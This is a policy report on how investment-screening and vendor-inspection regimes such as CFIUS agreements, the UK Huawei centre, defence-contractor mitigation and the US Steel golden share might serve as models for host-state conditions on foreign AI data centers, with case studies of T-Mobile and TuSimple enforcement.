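# National security agreements and vendor inspection regimes as models for conditions on foreign AI compute

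## What a host state might ask of a foreign AI data center, and where the models come from

A national security agreement is a binding contract between a government and a company with foreign owners. The company accepts limits on how it runs its business, and in return the government approves a purchase or licence it could have refused. The company may have to store data inside the country, report security breaches, or give a board seat to someone the government trusts. The United States has made such agreements with foreign investors and telephone companies for decades. A vendor inspection regime similarly requires a company that wants to sell equipment or software for sensitive networks to open its products to examiners. The UK spent more than ten years inspecting the code of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and several European and Asian governments now set terms for American cloud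 companies.

AI raises the same possibility. American companies are building large data centers in other countries to train and run AI models. The host state, the country where a data center is built, usually has to grant permits and a grid connection before anything can run there. In return, it might be able to ask for inspection, reporting and a say in governance. A compute condition is a duty that a host state attaches to its permission in this way.

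### AI compute and who controls it

AI compute means the specialised chips, and the data centers that house them, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Inference is using the trained model to answer users' queries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines weights as the "final mathematical parameters" that encode what the system has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

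Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them rent their chips from hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that most AI development took place on rented chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran most of the data centers outside China that could train large models. The hyperscaler may therefore hold the permits for a site in the host state, while the frontier developer renting the chips knows what the model can do. A government that signs an agreement only with the hyperscaler may get good information about the site's physical security but none about the model.

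A middle power is a country with real economic and diplomatic weight but no leading AI developers of its own, such as the UK, Japan, Korea or Canada. These countries start from a weak position. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". It found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated.

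A company that wants to build a data center needs permission from the country where it will stand, but that does not settle how much control the country will have over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among those with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. They still show how often two governments can claim authority over the same data center, the host state because the site is on its territory and the United States because the operator is American. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether either claim amounts to control depends on enforcement power,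 existing international agreements and whether the company cooperates.

### Why American companies build abroad

Companies build AI data centers abroad partly to be near users, because inference is faster at short distances, though a training run can take place almost anywhere. Electricity is a bigger reason. The largest sites need gigawatts, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes American projects that face slow permits, years of waiting for grid connections in some regions, and local opposition that has led some counties to stop new construction. Other countries offer spare energy, quick permits and subsidies, and Gulf states also offer capital.

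Speed seems to matter more than price. The core finding of the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* is that "time to power", the wait before a site can switch on, affects returns far more than energy costs or tax incentives do. A host state that can connect a site within a year therefore has something scarce to offer in return for conditions. But an inspection regime that adds a year of negotiation would remove the advantage that attracted the company.

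The American government may also narrow the choice. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that companies building AI data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax" (Daly and Cooper 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his officials, but he singled out a proposed site in Finland (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Ten days later, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Nie Duncan, Constant and colleagues 2026) made the opposite case, for global partnerships. If the tax is imposed, fewer companies will seek sites abroad, and a host state will gain less leverage from its power to refuse them.

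### Lever, undertakings, watcher, remedy

Governments' regimes for foreign technology companies differ in their law and history, but they share four elements. The state can refuse something the company wants, such as approval for a takeover, a licence or a public contract. The company makes promises to get it. Someone checks that the company keeps those promises, and there is a remedy if it does not.

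In a hypothetical case, an American frontier developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data center near a hydroelectric dam in a middle power. That country's law lets the energy minister refuse any grid connection above 100 megawatts, which gives the minister leverage to set conditions. In return for approval, the company signs an agreement to admit inspectors at two days' notice, to report within three days any break-in, theft of model weights or serious misbehaviour by a model on the site, and not to hand the site to another operator without the minister's consent. A security firm that the company pays and the ministry approves monitors compliance and reports to the ministry every quarter. In the second year, the firm discovers that the company took 21 days to report a break-in. The agreement sets a fine of $1 million for each day past the deadline, so the company owes $18 million. The ministry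 can also withhold power for the site's second building until the company has fixed its reporting.

Small changes would make this arrangement much weaker. If the agreement contained no fines, the ministry's only penalty would be to cut off the electricity. By the second year, local banks and hospitals might depend on the site, and nobody would expect a minister to shut it down over a late report. If the security firm could read the visitor logs but not monitor what the chips were doing, it could still catch an intruder but would have little chance of noticing a dangerous experiment. An inspector may also find a problem and be unable to do anything about it. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every AI evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings.

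The balance of leverage also shifts over time, though not always in the company's favour. Brookings warns American policymakers that host states may gain leverage over the United States once companies have sunk money into sites they cannot cheaply move. A ministry that can threaten to block the next building or refuse to renew a permit therefore keeps some leverage after the first building opens. But that leverage does not give it control of the model. If the ministry cut the power, the chips would stop, but the company could run a copy of the same weights in another country the same day.

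Some questions are best settled before anyone signs an agreement. The World Economic Forum (2026) advises governments that share AI infrastructure to write down who has physical access to the facility and which rules apply when two countries' laws conflict. In the invented case, the company would need to know which rules apply if the minister's inspectors asked to see records that American law required it to withhold.

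### The precedents

The oldest of the regimes is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which President Ford created in 1975. Since 1988, presidents have been able to block foreign takeovers of American businesses on security grounds. CFIUS allows some risky deals under a mitigation agreement, a binding set of promises that a company makes so that a government will allow something it could refuse. Team Telecom, a group of security departments that worked informally until a 2020 executive order gave it formal status, does similar work for telecom licences. It reviews companies with foreign owners that want to carry American communications.

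The UK's Huawei evaluation centre opened in 2010. Huawei paid for it, British officials oversaw it, and its staff searched the company's equipment and code for weaknesses that could endanger British networks. Project Texas, which became public in 2022, was TikTok's proposal to the American government to ease fears about the video app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The American software company Oracle was to host American users' data and inspect the app's code.

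In the remaining cases, the foreign companies are American. Since 2021, French and German companies have been setting up sovereign clouds on Microsoft and Google technology to keep foreign owners and governments from accessing the data or shutting down the service. Korea (since 2016), Japan (since 2020) and Australia (since 2021) have run schemes that assess the security of cloud or hosting companies that want government business. In 2025, the UK government proposed bringing data centers under its cyber security law.

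Most of these regimes guard against espionage, sabotage or foreign control, but a host state might also worry about what an AI model can do, regardless of who owns it.

### Who has proposed conditions on AI compute

Proposals to inspect AI data centers are a few years old, and their usual model is nuclear energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed steps for governments that want to know what companies train on their territory. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Auditors of the biggest data centers would then receive anonymised reports on how customers used the chips. Belfield wrote, "In time, this could even involve inspections by regulators." The inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the usage reports matched what they found. An international agency would later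 harmonise and monitor the national regimes. Belfield's plan relies on control of access to advanced chips, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. Few middle powers control the supply of chips, so a host state would have to make access to land, permits or electricity conditional on oversight instead.

The American government tried a modest version of such reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of frontier training runs, report large data centers and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

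Even some people who want verification object to inspecting data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) presents an argument for monitoring chips instead. There are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers, some of them run classified government networks, and more than 80 percent of the sector's power use is unrelated to AI. These are good objections to requiring inspections of every data center in a country. They are weaker against a compute condition on one new site, where the government already knows the address and the purpose, though classified work would still be a problem if the site took on government customers.

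Other writers want host states to ask for secure access to AI instead. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for middle powers, proposes "compute for access". In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that governments should host data centers under framework agreements that protect them from price rises, throttled supply and cut-offs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Leicht described the goal as guaranteed access to frontier models "at least at parity with the US commercial market". Leicht added that the United Arab Emirates could not ask for much because getting Washington to allow the chip exports was already difficult. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, goes much further and suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centers, so that they could destroy the centers if the United States withdrew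 access. A host state could ask for both inspection rights and access guarantees, but its bargaining power is limited, and using it to secure supply will leave less for oversight.

A few proposals come closer to addressing safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that American export packages include "sovereign evaluations toolkits", hardware and software that partner countries could use to test American models themselves. Its reason is commercial, since buyers may hesitate to buy models they cannot check. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for common standards among democracies for transparency and incident reporting. Neither proposal makes permission for a data center depend on the company agreeing to conditions.

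So far the firmer conditions have come from Washington, not from host states. A middle power that tries to negotiate inspection rights may therefore face demands in return. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described an American programme that eases chip exports to approved foreign data centers if they meet security standards, and that may also require on-site reviews, reporting and commitments from the host government. War on the Rocks describes the United States as tying AI investment in the Gulf to governance safeguards, though CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that American policy still has gaps in its oversight mechanisms. *Sovereign by necessity?* expects that states may have to accept limits on Chinese technology, or align their public purchasing with Washington, to keep their access to frontier AI.

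Few papers in this literature seem to borrow directly from CFIUS, the Huawei centre or Project Texas. Collins and Bronk's (2025) paper on secure data centers, in *AI Geoeconomics*, comes close. It opens with a recollection by Simeon Gilding, a former head of signals intelligence and offensive cyber operations at Australia's electronic spy agency. His team had asked what it could do with a 5G supplier if it had the powers that Chinese law gives Beijing over Chinese companies. The team concluded that it could do a great deal without anyone knowing, and that by the time anyone found out, it would be too late to reverse billions of dollars of investment.

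## How CFIUS agreements are negotiated, monitored and enforced

Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives CFIUS authority over "covered transactions", mainly deals in which a foreign investor gains control of an American business. These also include some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land near military sites, airports and ports. The law usually doesn't cover a foreign company that builds a new plant away from such sites. Most new data centers would be projects of this kind, so a host state that copied Section 721 word for word would have little authority over them.

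CFIUS reviews many investors from friendly countries. Investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada filed the most separate deals for full review in 2025, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress CY 2025*. Chinese investors made more filings, but the law firm Pillsbury's summary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, suggests that they more often had to withdraw a filing and start again. Few cases involve businesses similar to AI compute. Between 2023 and 2025, only 12 filings for full review concerned companies that provide computing infrastructure, data processing or web hosting.

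### From notice to decision

Filing is voluntary for most deals but mandatory for some investments in critical technology and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Many companies file voluntarily because clearance brings a "safe harbor," which means neither CFIUS nor the President will review the deal again unless the companies made a material misstatement or seriously broke an agreement. CFIUS can review an unreported deal even after it has closed. In 2025 its staff identified thousands of potential unreported deals, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for filings on nine.

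A company can submit either a full notice or a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. In 2025 CFIUS handled 140 declarations and 207 notices. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If officials need longer, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, as they did for 114 of the 207 notices. In extraordinary circumstances they can add another 15 days. If CFIUS then refers the deal to the President, the President has 15 days to decide.

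During this time officials assess the risk. CFIUS's regulations require them to consider threat, vulnerability and consequence before they demand terms or refer a deal. Threat means the foreign investor's intent and capability to do harm. Vulnerability means the features of the American business that would let someone do harm through it. Consequence means the damage that could follow if the investor exploited the vulnerability.

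Suppose a foreign state's investment fund wants to buy a company that stores American hospital records. To assess the threat, reviewers would ask whether the fund's government collects such data and whether the fund takes orders from it. To assess the vulnerability, they would ask how easily the new owner could get at the records. The consequence depends on what a foreign intelligence service could do with the records, such as finding officials whose illnesses might make them easier to blackmail. Most mitigation terms reduce vulnerability, because a contract with the company can keep the owner away from the records but cannot change what the foreign government wants or make the records less sensitive.

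If the analysis shows a risk that other laws do not address, CFIUS proposes terms. Section 721 requires it to consider whether the terms will be effective and whether officials can verify and enforce them. The companies can accept the terms, negotiate or abandon the deal. Those that need more time usually ask to withdraw the notice and refile it, which restarts the review period. If a case takes two full rounds and then goes to the President, the companies could wait 195 days, not counting extensions or the weeks spent on drafts. Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active* describes a November 2024 rule that let CFIUS set deadlines in these negotiations and demand more information, including from third parties.

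When the two sides agree, the company signs a national security agreement with one or more of the departments that sit on CFIUS, and CFIUS clears the deal. For smaller matters, a company may give a letter of assurance instead. CFIUS can also impose terms by order.

### Why companies agree

Presidents rarely have to use their power to block a deal, or to order a sale if the deal has already closed. From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents made nine decisions. Companies withdrew 536 notices in that period after an investigation had begun, though many of those deals later came back with terms attached.

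In 2025, companies withdrew 61 notices, in most cases after CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a security risk and they wanted time to consider CFIUS's terms. They refiled in 51 cases and abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the remaining seven, CFIUS had either found no terms that would resolve the risk or proposed terms that the companies refused.

A company that holds out also loses its privacy, because the President must announce a decision publicly, whereas CFIUS must keep filings confidential. An investor who insists on a presidential decision may therefore face a public ruling that its ownership endangers the country. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress CY 2022* mentions that companies sometimes agree to sell the whole American business so that CFIUS will not refer the deal to the President.

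CFIUS keeps its leverage after the deal closes. If a company makes a material misstatement or seriously breaches its agreement, CFIUS can withdraw the safe harbor and review the deal again, which could lead to a forced sale. It can also seek a court injunction, agree on a repair plan with penalties for breaking it, or require the company to file its future covered deals for up to five years. A host state that relied on a one-off building permit would have no comparable leverage.

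### The standard terms

CFIUS does not publish its agreements, but its annual reports list the kinds of promises they contain. The table groups the main ones. Agreements may also let the government influence the company from within, for instance through a board member it has approved.

| Type of term | What the company promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access and technology transfer | To keep certain data, trade secrets or technical information from the foreign owner | TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, had to keep source code from its Chinese division |
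| Domestic location | To keep certain facilities, equipment and operations in the United States | The company tells the government before it moves stored data, and the government can object |
| Staff and visitors | To keep certain categories of people out of certain jobs | A security officer approves visits by foreign nationals in advance |
| Vendors | To buy certain products or services only from authorised suppliers | The company vets a contractor's contract before it gives the contractor access to its systems |
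| Supply | To keep supplying the US government for a set period | The company consults officials before it takes certain business decisions |
| Reporting | To send regular reports and disclose suspected breaches | T-Mobile had to report unauthorised access to sensitive data |
| Outside checks | To admit inspectors, auditors or a third-party monitor | The monitor must avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them to the government |

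Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector can visit a building to confirm that the servers are there, but it is far harder to confirm that no engineer has described an algorithm to a colleague abroad. CFIUS partly addresses this problem by asking for arrangements that make forbidden transfers harder, such as separate computer networks or limits on contact between the American business and its investor. An inspector can check that the networks are separate, but this separation will not stop an employee with permission to use both from moving information between them.

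Companies can breach even simple terms. In one case that CFIUS describes on its enforcement page, an American business had promised to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website, but the statement was missing twice. The company paid $990,000. It had no proper compliance procedures or training, and it did not report the lapses itself.

### Who checks, and how often

For each agreement, the Treasury names at least one monitoring agency, a department that checks whether the company keeps its promises. Since 2019 the Treasury has always named itself and at least one other. The agency usually starts with a meeting to settle what the terms mean in practice. It may then require written procedures, staff training and regular reports. The company must tell the agency about suspected breaches. Officials can also ask questions or make site visits, where they interview executives and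 ordinary staff, look through records and systems, and test who can get into which rooms and accounts.

Some agreements add an outside auditor or a third-party monitor, a firm that the company pays and the government approves. This gives the agency regular information without using its own staff. But the monitor depends on the company for its fees, which helps explain the rules on conflicts of interest.

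CFIUS's annual reports show how often it uses these agreements and how often it makes site visits. The 2024 figures come from its *Annual Report to Congress CY 2024*. The 2023 figures come from two law firms' summaries, Wiley's *CFIUS Annual Report For 2023 Highlights Increasing Focus on Compliance and Enforcement* and Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report 2023* (2024), and from Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024).

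| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices filed | 286 | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Notices with any mitigation measures | 52 | 43 | 25 | 25 |
| Notices cleared with an agreement | 41 | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| Agreements and conditions under monitoring | 214 | 246 | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 44 | 43 | 79 | 40 |
| Penalties disclosed | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Most notices to CFIUS do not lead to mitigation measures. In 2025 CFIUS attached them to 25 notices, about 12 percent of the total, down from 18 percent in 2022 and 2023. It cleared 15 of those deals with an agreement. In some of the others, it attached terms to a deal that the companies were abandoning or set temporary protections while it was still deciding. The President prohibited two of the 25 purchases.

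There were 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six agreements under monitoring. At that rate, if no company was visited twice in a year, the average company would see inspectors once every six years. The 2025 figure was close to those for 2022 and 2023, while 2024 was unusual, with 79 visits. The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and what CFIUS calls "considerable staffing shortages" probably account for part of the drop from 2024. CFIUS does not publish how many virtual reviews or outside audits took place, so other checks may have replaced some of the visits.

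A host state with two or three large AI sites could visit each of them every month with a small team, but it would have difficulty finding the necessary expertise. CFIUS's monitors, by contrast, can draw on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and in 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine investments.

### The 2025 policy against open-ended agreements

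Long agreements cost companies money and take up officials' time. In February 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that promised easier entry for investors from allied countries and a tougher line on adversaries. It also directed CFIUS to stop using complex, open-ended agreements. According to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, the memorandum calls for "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" instead of perpetual duties. Covington's *Overview and Key Takeaways from CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes this as a departure from practice under President Biden.

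The 2025 figures show little sign that the policy had taken hold, which should have meant fewer new agreements or more terminations of old ones. Notices cleared with an agreement fell from 16 to 15. They had fallen from 35 to 16 in 2024, before the policy existed, a decline that HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* (2025) called considerable. CFIUS terminated 23 agreements and conditions in 2025, two fewer than the year before, and materially modified four in each year. The total under monitoring fell by eight, but it had also fallen by four in 2024.

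Pillsbury thinks that the smaller total may reflect early efforts to carry out the policy, but Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* concludes that the policy has "not yet meaningfully changed CFIUS practice". The evidence favours Fenwick's view, at least for mitigation. CFIUS's examples of terms from 2025 still include annual reports, independent audits and security officers, all of which can continue for as long as the foreign owner stays. The 2025 list leaves out two duties that were on the 2024 list, to report foreign sales and to give notice before collaborating with people in certain countries. But both lists only give examples, so CFIUS may still use those terms. The best test would be whether new agreements have end dates, but CFIUS does not publish that.

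The policy has had a clearer effect on how investors enter the review process. In 2025 the Treasury began a pilot programme that collects information from trusted investors before they file, so that their cases can move faster.

A time limit works best for promises a company can finish, such as selling a subsidiary or moving its servers. A promise to keep the company's owner away from sensitive data has to continue, because the risk lasts as long as the ownership does. Reporting on AI models would also have to continue, since a data center may run a different model every few months.

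### Penalties, and the T-Mobile case

Before 2023, CFIUS had announced only two penalties in nearly 50 years, of $1 million and $750,000. It then imposed four in 2023 and five in 2024. The penalties in the cases it describes total about $1.3 million for 2023 and almost $88 million for 2024.

Most of the 2024 total came from T-Mobile, the American phone company, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data. It also failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's efforts to investigate and limit the harm. CFIUS concluded that the breaches had harmed national security and settled on a penalty of $60 million.

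CFIUS made the case public on its website in August 2024. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) called the decision to name the company a break with past practice. CFIUS could say more than usual because T-Mobile had itself disclosed the agreement. T-Mobile said that technical problems had affected a few requests for information from law enforcement agencies. CFIUS's account leaves out how it first discovered the breach, but the complaint about slow reporting suggests that T-Mobile did provide at least some of the information, but late.

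The fine was the largest in CFIUS's history, though small for a national phone company. CFIUS was also slow to impose it, issuing its first notice of penalty in 2023, about two years after the last breach, and settling the following year. An ordinary company, part of a corporate group from an allied country, had trouble with its systems and did not tell the government quickly enough. Nothing made public suggests a hostile owner or deliberate disloyalty. An American AI developer could easily fail in the same way at a site abroad.

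CFIUS can obtain more than a penalty, as another 2024 case shows. A foreign buyer had agreed that certain sensitive assets would go into a protected subsidiary when its purchase closed. The companies did not ensure this, so the buyer may have been able to access the assets. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and the parties accepted an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive if they completed the sale and other corrective steps.

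Many breaches lead to no penalty. For a first, accidental and limited breach with little potential for harm, the monitoring agencies may send a letter that records the violation and can count against the company later. CFIUS judged a letter to be enough in some cases that sound serious. One company transferred assets to a business controlled by certain foreign persons, in violation of a CFIUS order, and another failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property.

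### Gaps in the public record

CFIUS disclosed no penalties for 2025, although A&O Shearman and Fenwick both note that its agencies found breaches. Pillsbury warns that CFIUS may have imposed penalties it did not disclose. The only formal findings CFIUS reported for the year were two against companies that had failed to make a mandatory filing.

Nobody outside the government can work out a compliance rate from these numbers, because CFIUS does not publish how many breaches it finds, how serious they are, or how many the companies themselves report. A handful of penalties in a year, with more than 200 agreements under monitoring, could mean that most companies comply or that officials miss most breaches. The jump in penalties in 2023 and 2024 probably resulted more from CFIUS's decision to put more staff into enforcement than from any change in how companies behaved.

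Even the count of penalties is uncertain. CFIUS's enforcement page describes three cases for 2023 and four for 2024, one fewer each year than the totals in its annual reports. The difference may depend on when CFIUS treats a case as closed, or CFIUS may have chosen not to describe some cases.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because companies give CFIUS business plans and details of their weaknesses that they would not want rivals or spies to read, and they might share less if the documents became public. But the secrecy leaves other governments with lists of terms and almost no evidence about which ones work. A host state could avoid this problem by publishing redacted agreements and a yearly count of breaches.

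### TuSimple

The best-documented failure involved TuSimple, a San Diego company that developed self-driving trucks. CFIUS became interested because Sun Dream, part of the Chinese internet company Sina, held 20 percent of TuSimple when it went public in April 2021. TuSimple signed a national security agreement on 18 February 2022. Under the terms reported in FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends*, TuSimple would limit access to certain data, adopt a plan to control its technology, and appoint a security officer and a security director, the latter to chair a new government security committee on its board. Sun Dream would not increase its stake or replace its two departing directors.

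The agreement let TuSimple keep its business in China. Its chief legal officer told Bloomberg News that the company would withhold some information, including source code and algorithms, from its Chinese division, and called the result "a successful outcome". Engineers in both countries would therefore work on related products, with limits on what one group could tell the other.

According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation excerpted in OODA Loop's *The Self-Driving Truck Startup That Siphoned Trade Secrets to Chinese Companies*, TuSimple sent a large amount of data to a firm owned by Beijing a week after promising to stop giving sensitive technology to Chinese partners. The truck maker Foton had asked for details from TuSimple's test drives in Texas. An American employee complained to a colleague in a chat message that the request was time-consuming.

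The arrangements inside the company then broke down. Bloomberg Law's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025) recounts that in June 2022 Sina's chief executive, Charles Chao, showed TuSimple's chief executive a promotional video for Hydron, a second self-driving truck company that Chao's firm was backing. By late October the press was reporting that CFIUS was investigating a possible breach of the agreement, according to The China Project's *Self-driving trucks with Chinese ties face a long road ahead* (2023). TuSimple fired one of its founders, Xiaodi Hou, on 30 October. Ten days later Hou and the other founder, Mo Chen, used their majority of the votes to dismiss all four independent directors, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple denies report of push for espionage investigation*. Those directors were supposed to enforce the agreement from within the company.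 TuSimple later appointed new directors, including a new security director.

In December 2023, before CFIUS had finished its case, two shareholders sued, alleging that Chen and others had moved trade secrets to TuSimple's Chinese business and to Hydron, which Chen had founded. BLB&G's *Wilhoite, et al. v. Hou, et al*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers, says that a federal court restricted such transfers in January 2024. The order also barred the defendants from violating the national security agreement, Courthouse News reported. The parties later agreed to settle for $42.5 million and changes to how the company was run. According to FreightWaves, CFIUS and TuSimple settled CFIUS's case over the empty security posts and the possible transfer of intellectual property in May 2024, and TuSimple admitted no fault.

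CFIUS's enforcement page describes an $8.5 million penalty that year against an unnamed company whose majority shareholders had removed all its independent directors and left the security director's post vacant. The facts match TuSimple's, though *TuSimple lessons to be learnt*, a Law4Startups newsletter, gives the fine as $6 million. The fine did not recover the data, and the settlement came more than two years after the reported transfer to Foton.

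It is still unclear whether that transfer broke the agreement, because the agreement's text is not public. In *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations* (May 2025), Senator Hawley asked the Justice Department to investigate and accused the company of "blatant disregard" for its promises. Law4Startups, however, reports that CFIUS found no technical breach in the data sharing. If that report is right, the terms may not have covered that partner or that kind of data, or some of them may not yet have taken effect, and better drafting could prevent such a failure. If Hawley is right, officials needed a way to see the transfer as it happened, which a security committee that met periodically could not provide.

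## Government rights inside the company: directors, security committees and vetoes

A government can influence a foreign-owned company without buying it, for example through a security director and a board committee like TuSimple's. The most detailed rules cover American defence contractors with foreign owners. A contractor that is mostly foreign-owned must accept limits on those owners' influence before it can do classified work.

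The table lists the main arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest. The American terms come from the federal rule in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) and from *Mitigation Agreements* by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which monitors these contractors. The observer is a British arrangement, and the golden share comes from the US Steel deal.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Duties owed to | What they can see | What they can stop |
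|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer | Management, with the security committee chair's agreement | The company, under the committee's authority | Security records, visits, networks | Little alone, but can take a breach to the committee |
| Board observer | The government | The government | Board meetings and papers, as far as the order allows | Nothing, since observers normally have no vote |
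| Security director | The company or its owner, with government approval | The company, consistent with national security | Board papers and security reports | One vote, unless the agreement adds a veto |
| Security committee | Its members are the outside directors and cleared company officers on the board | The same as for a security director | Breaches, security plans, contacts with the owner | Visits and practices that break the agreement |
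| Special security agreement | The government approves three outside directors, and the owner keeps one or two seats | The same as for a security director | The company's board business and security records | The owner's access to secrets, but not its ordinary business decisions |
| Proxy board | The government approves three citizens who vote the owner's shares | The same as for a security director | Everything in the local company | Almost any business decision |
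| Golden share | The government holds the share | No duty to the company as a director would have | What the company discloses when it seeks consent | Only the decisions on an agreed list |

A golden share comes last because it can block the owner's biggest decisions but, unlike a proxy board, leaves the owner in charge of daily business.

### How much control the owner gives up

The American rules match the arrangement to the size of the foreign stake. DCSA gives the example of a British investor who owns 10 percent of a contractor and cannot elect a director. The contractor's board may need only to pass a resolution that names the investor and certifies that he will not get classified information. If a Danish company owns 25 percent and can name a director, the contractor may sign a security control agreement. The agreement puts at least one outside director on the board, an American citizen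 with a security clearance and no earlier ties to the contractor or its owner.

When a foreign company controls the contractor, there are two main options. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a direct voice in the business but cannot have a majority on the board. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to three American citizens who run the company independently. They need the owner's consent only to sell a substantial part of the company, pledge its assets or shares, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust is almost the same, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

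An owner that gives up more control gets easier access to classified contracts in return. A contractor with a proxy board can compete for any classified contract, while one with a special security agreement may need a government finding that its access to top secret material is in the national interest. A host state could offer a similar bargain, for example by granting a larger grid connection to a company that accepts a stronger security committee.

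All these agreements except the board resolution require a government security committee, which must ensure that the company investigates and reports breaches. The company must also write detailed plans for staying separate from its parent. One plan maps the computer networks the two share, and the company generally cannot have offices at its parent's address. Every year the committee's chair sends the government a report that must describe every breach, accidental or deliberate, and officials meet the committee to discuss it. Special security and proxy agreements expire after five years, so the government can regularly renegotiate them.

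Outside directors have to serve both the company and the state. DCSA's paper on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, tells them to act in the company's best interests, but consistently with national security. A separate DCSA paper lists maximising shareholder value among a board's ordinary functions, then adds the duty to keep classified information from the foreign parent. These duties probably don't conflict often over who may read a secret file, but they would conflict more often if a host state expected a director to oppose the launch of a profitable AI model.

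### The US Steel golden share

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, but President Trump approved it that June after the companies signed a national security agreement. Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, and the American government received a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions and appoint one director but pays no dividend.

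The company's charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces, requires Trump's written consent while he is president. At other times the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. Without consent, US Steel may not:

- change its charter, except as the national security agreement allows;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad;
- reduce, waive or delay the promised investments;
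- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, apart from temporary idling and emergencies outside its control;
- ignore the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade cases;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85 percent of a market index;
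- take direct financial assistance from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans and for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- make material changes to where it gets steel and raw materials in the United States, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers.

Some accounts add a veto on moving jobs overseas, though it does not appear separately among these ten.

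Lawyers disagree about how new the deal is. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global (2025) that it was in many ways close to what CFIUS often does. But he knew of no earlier CFIUS case that required a company to make capital investments. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, called the president's direct involvement "virtually unprecedented".

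The government threatened to use its new power within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop production at Granite City while continuing to pay the workers. According to Fortune (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, said he would not allow it and warned that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days. In a letter dated 20 November, Trump (2025) delegated the vetoes to a Commerce under secretary and appointed another Commerce official to the board.

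Granite City was an easy test of a government veto because a steel plant cannot close without its workers noticing. A government would have to find out about an AI training run before it could veto it.

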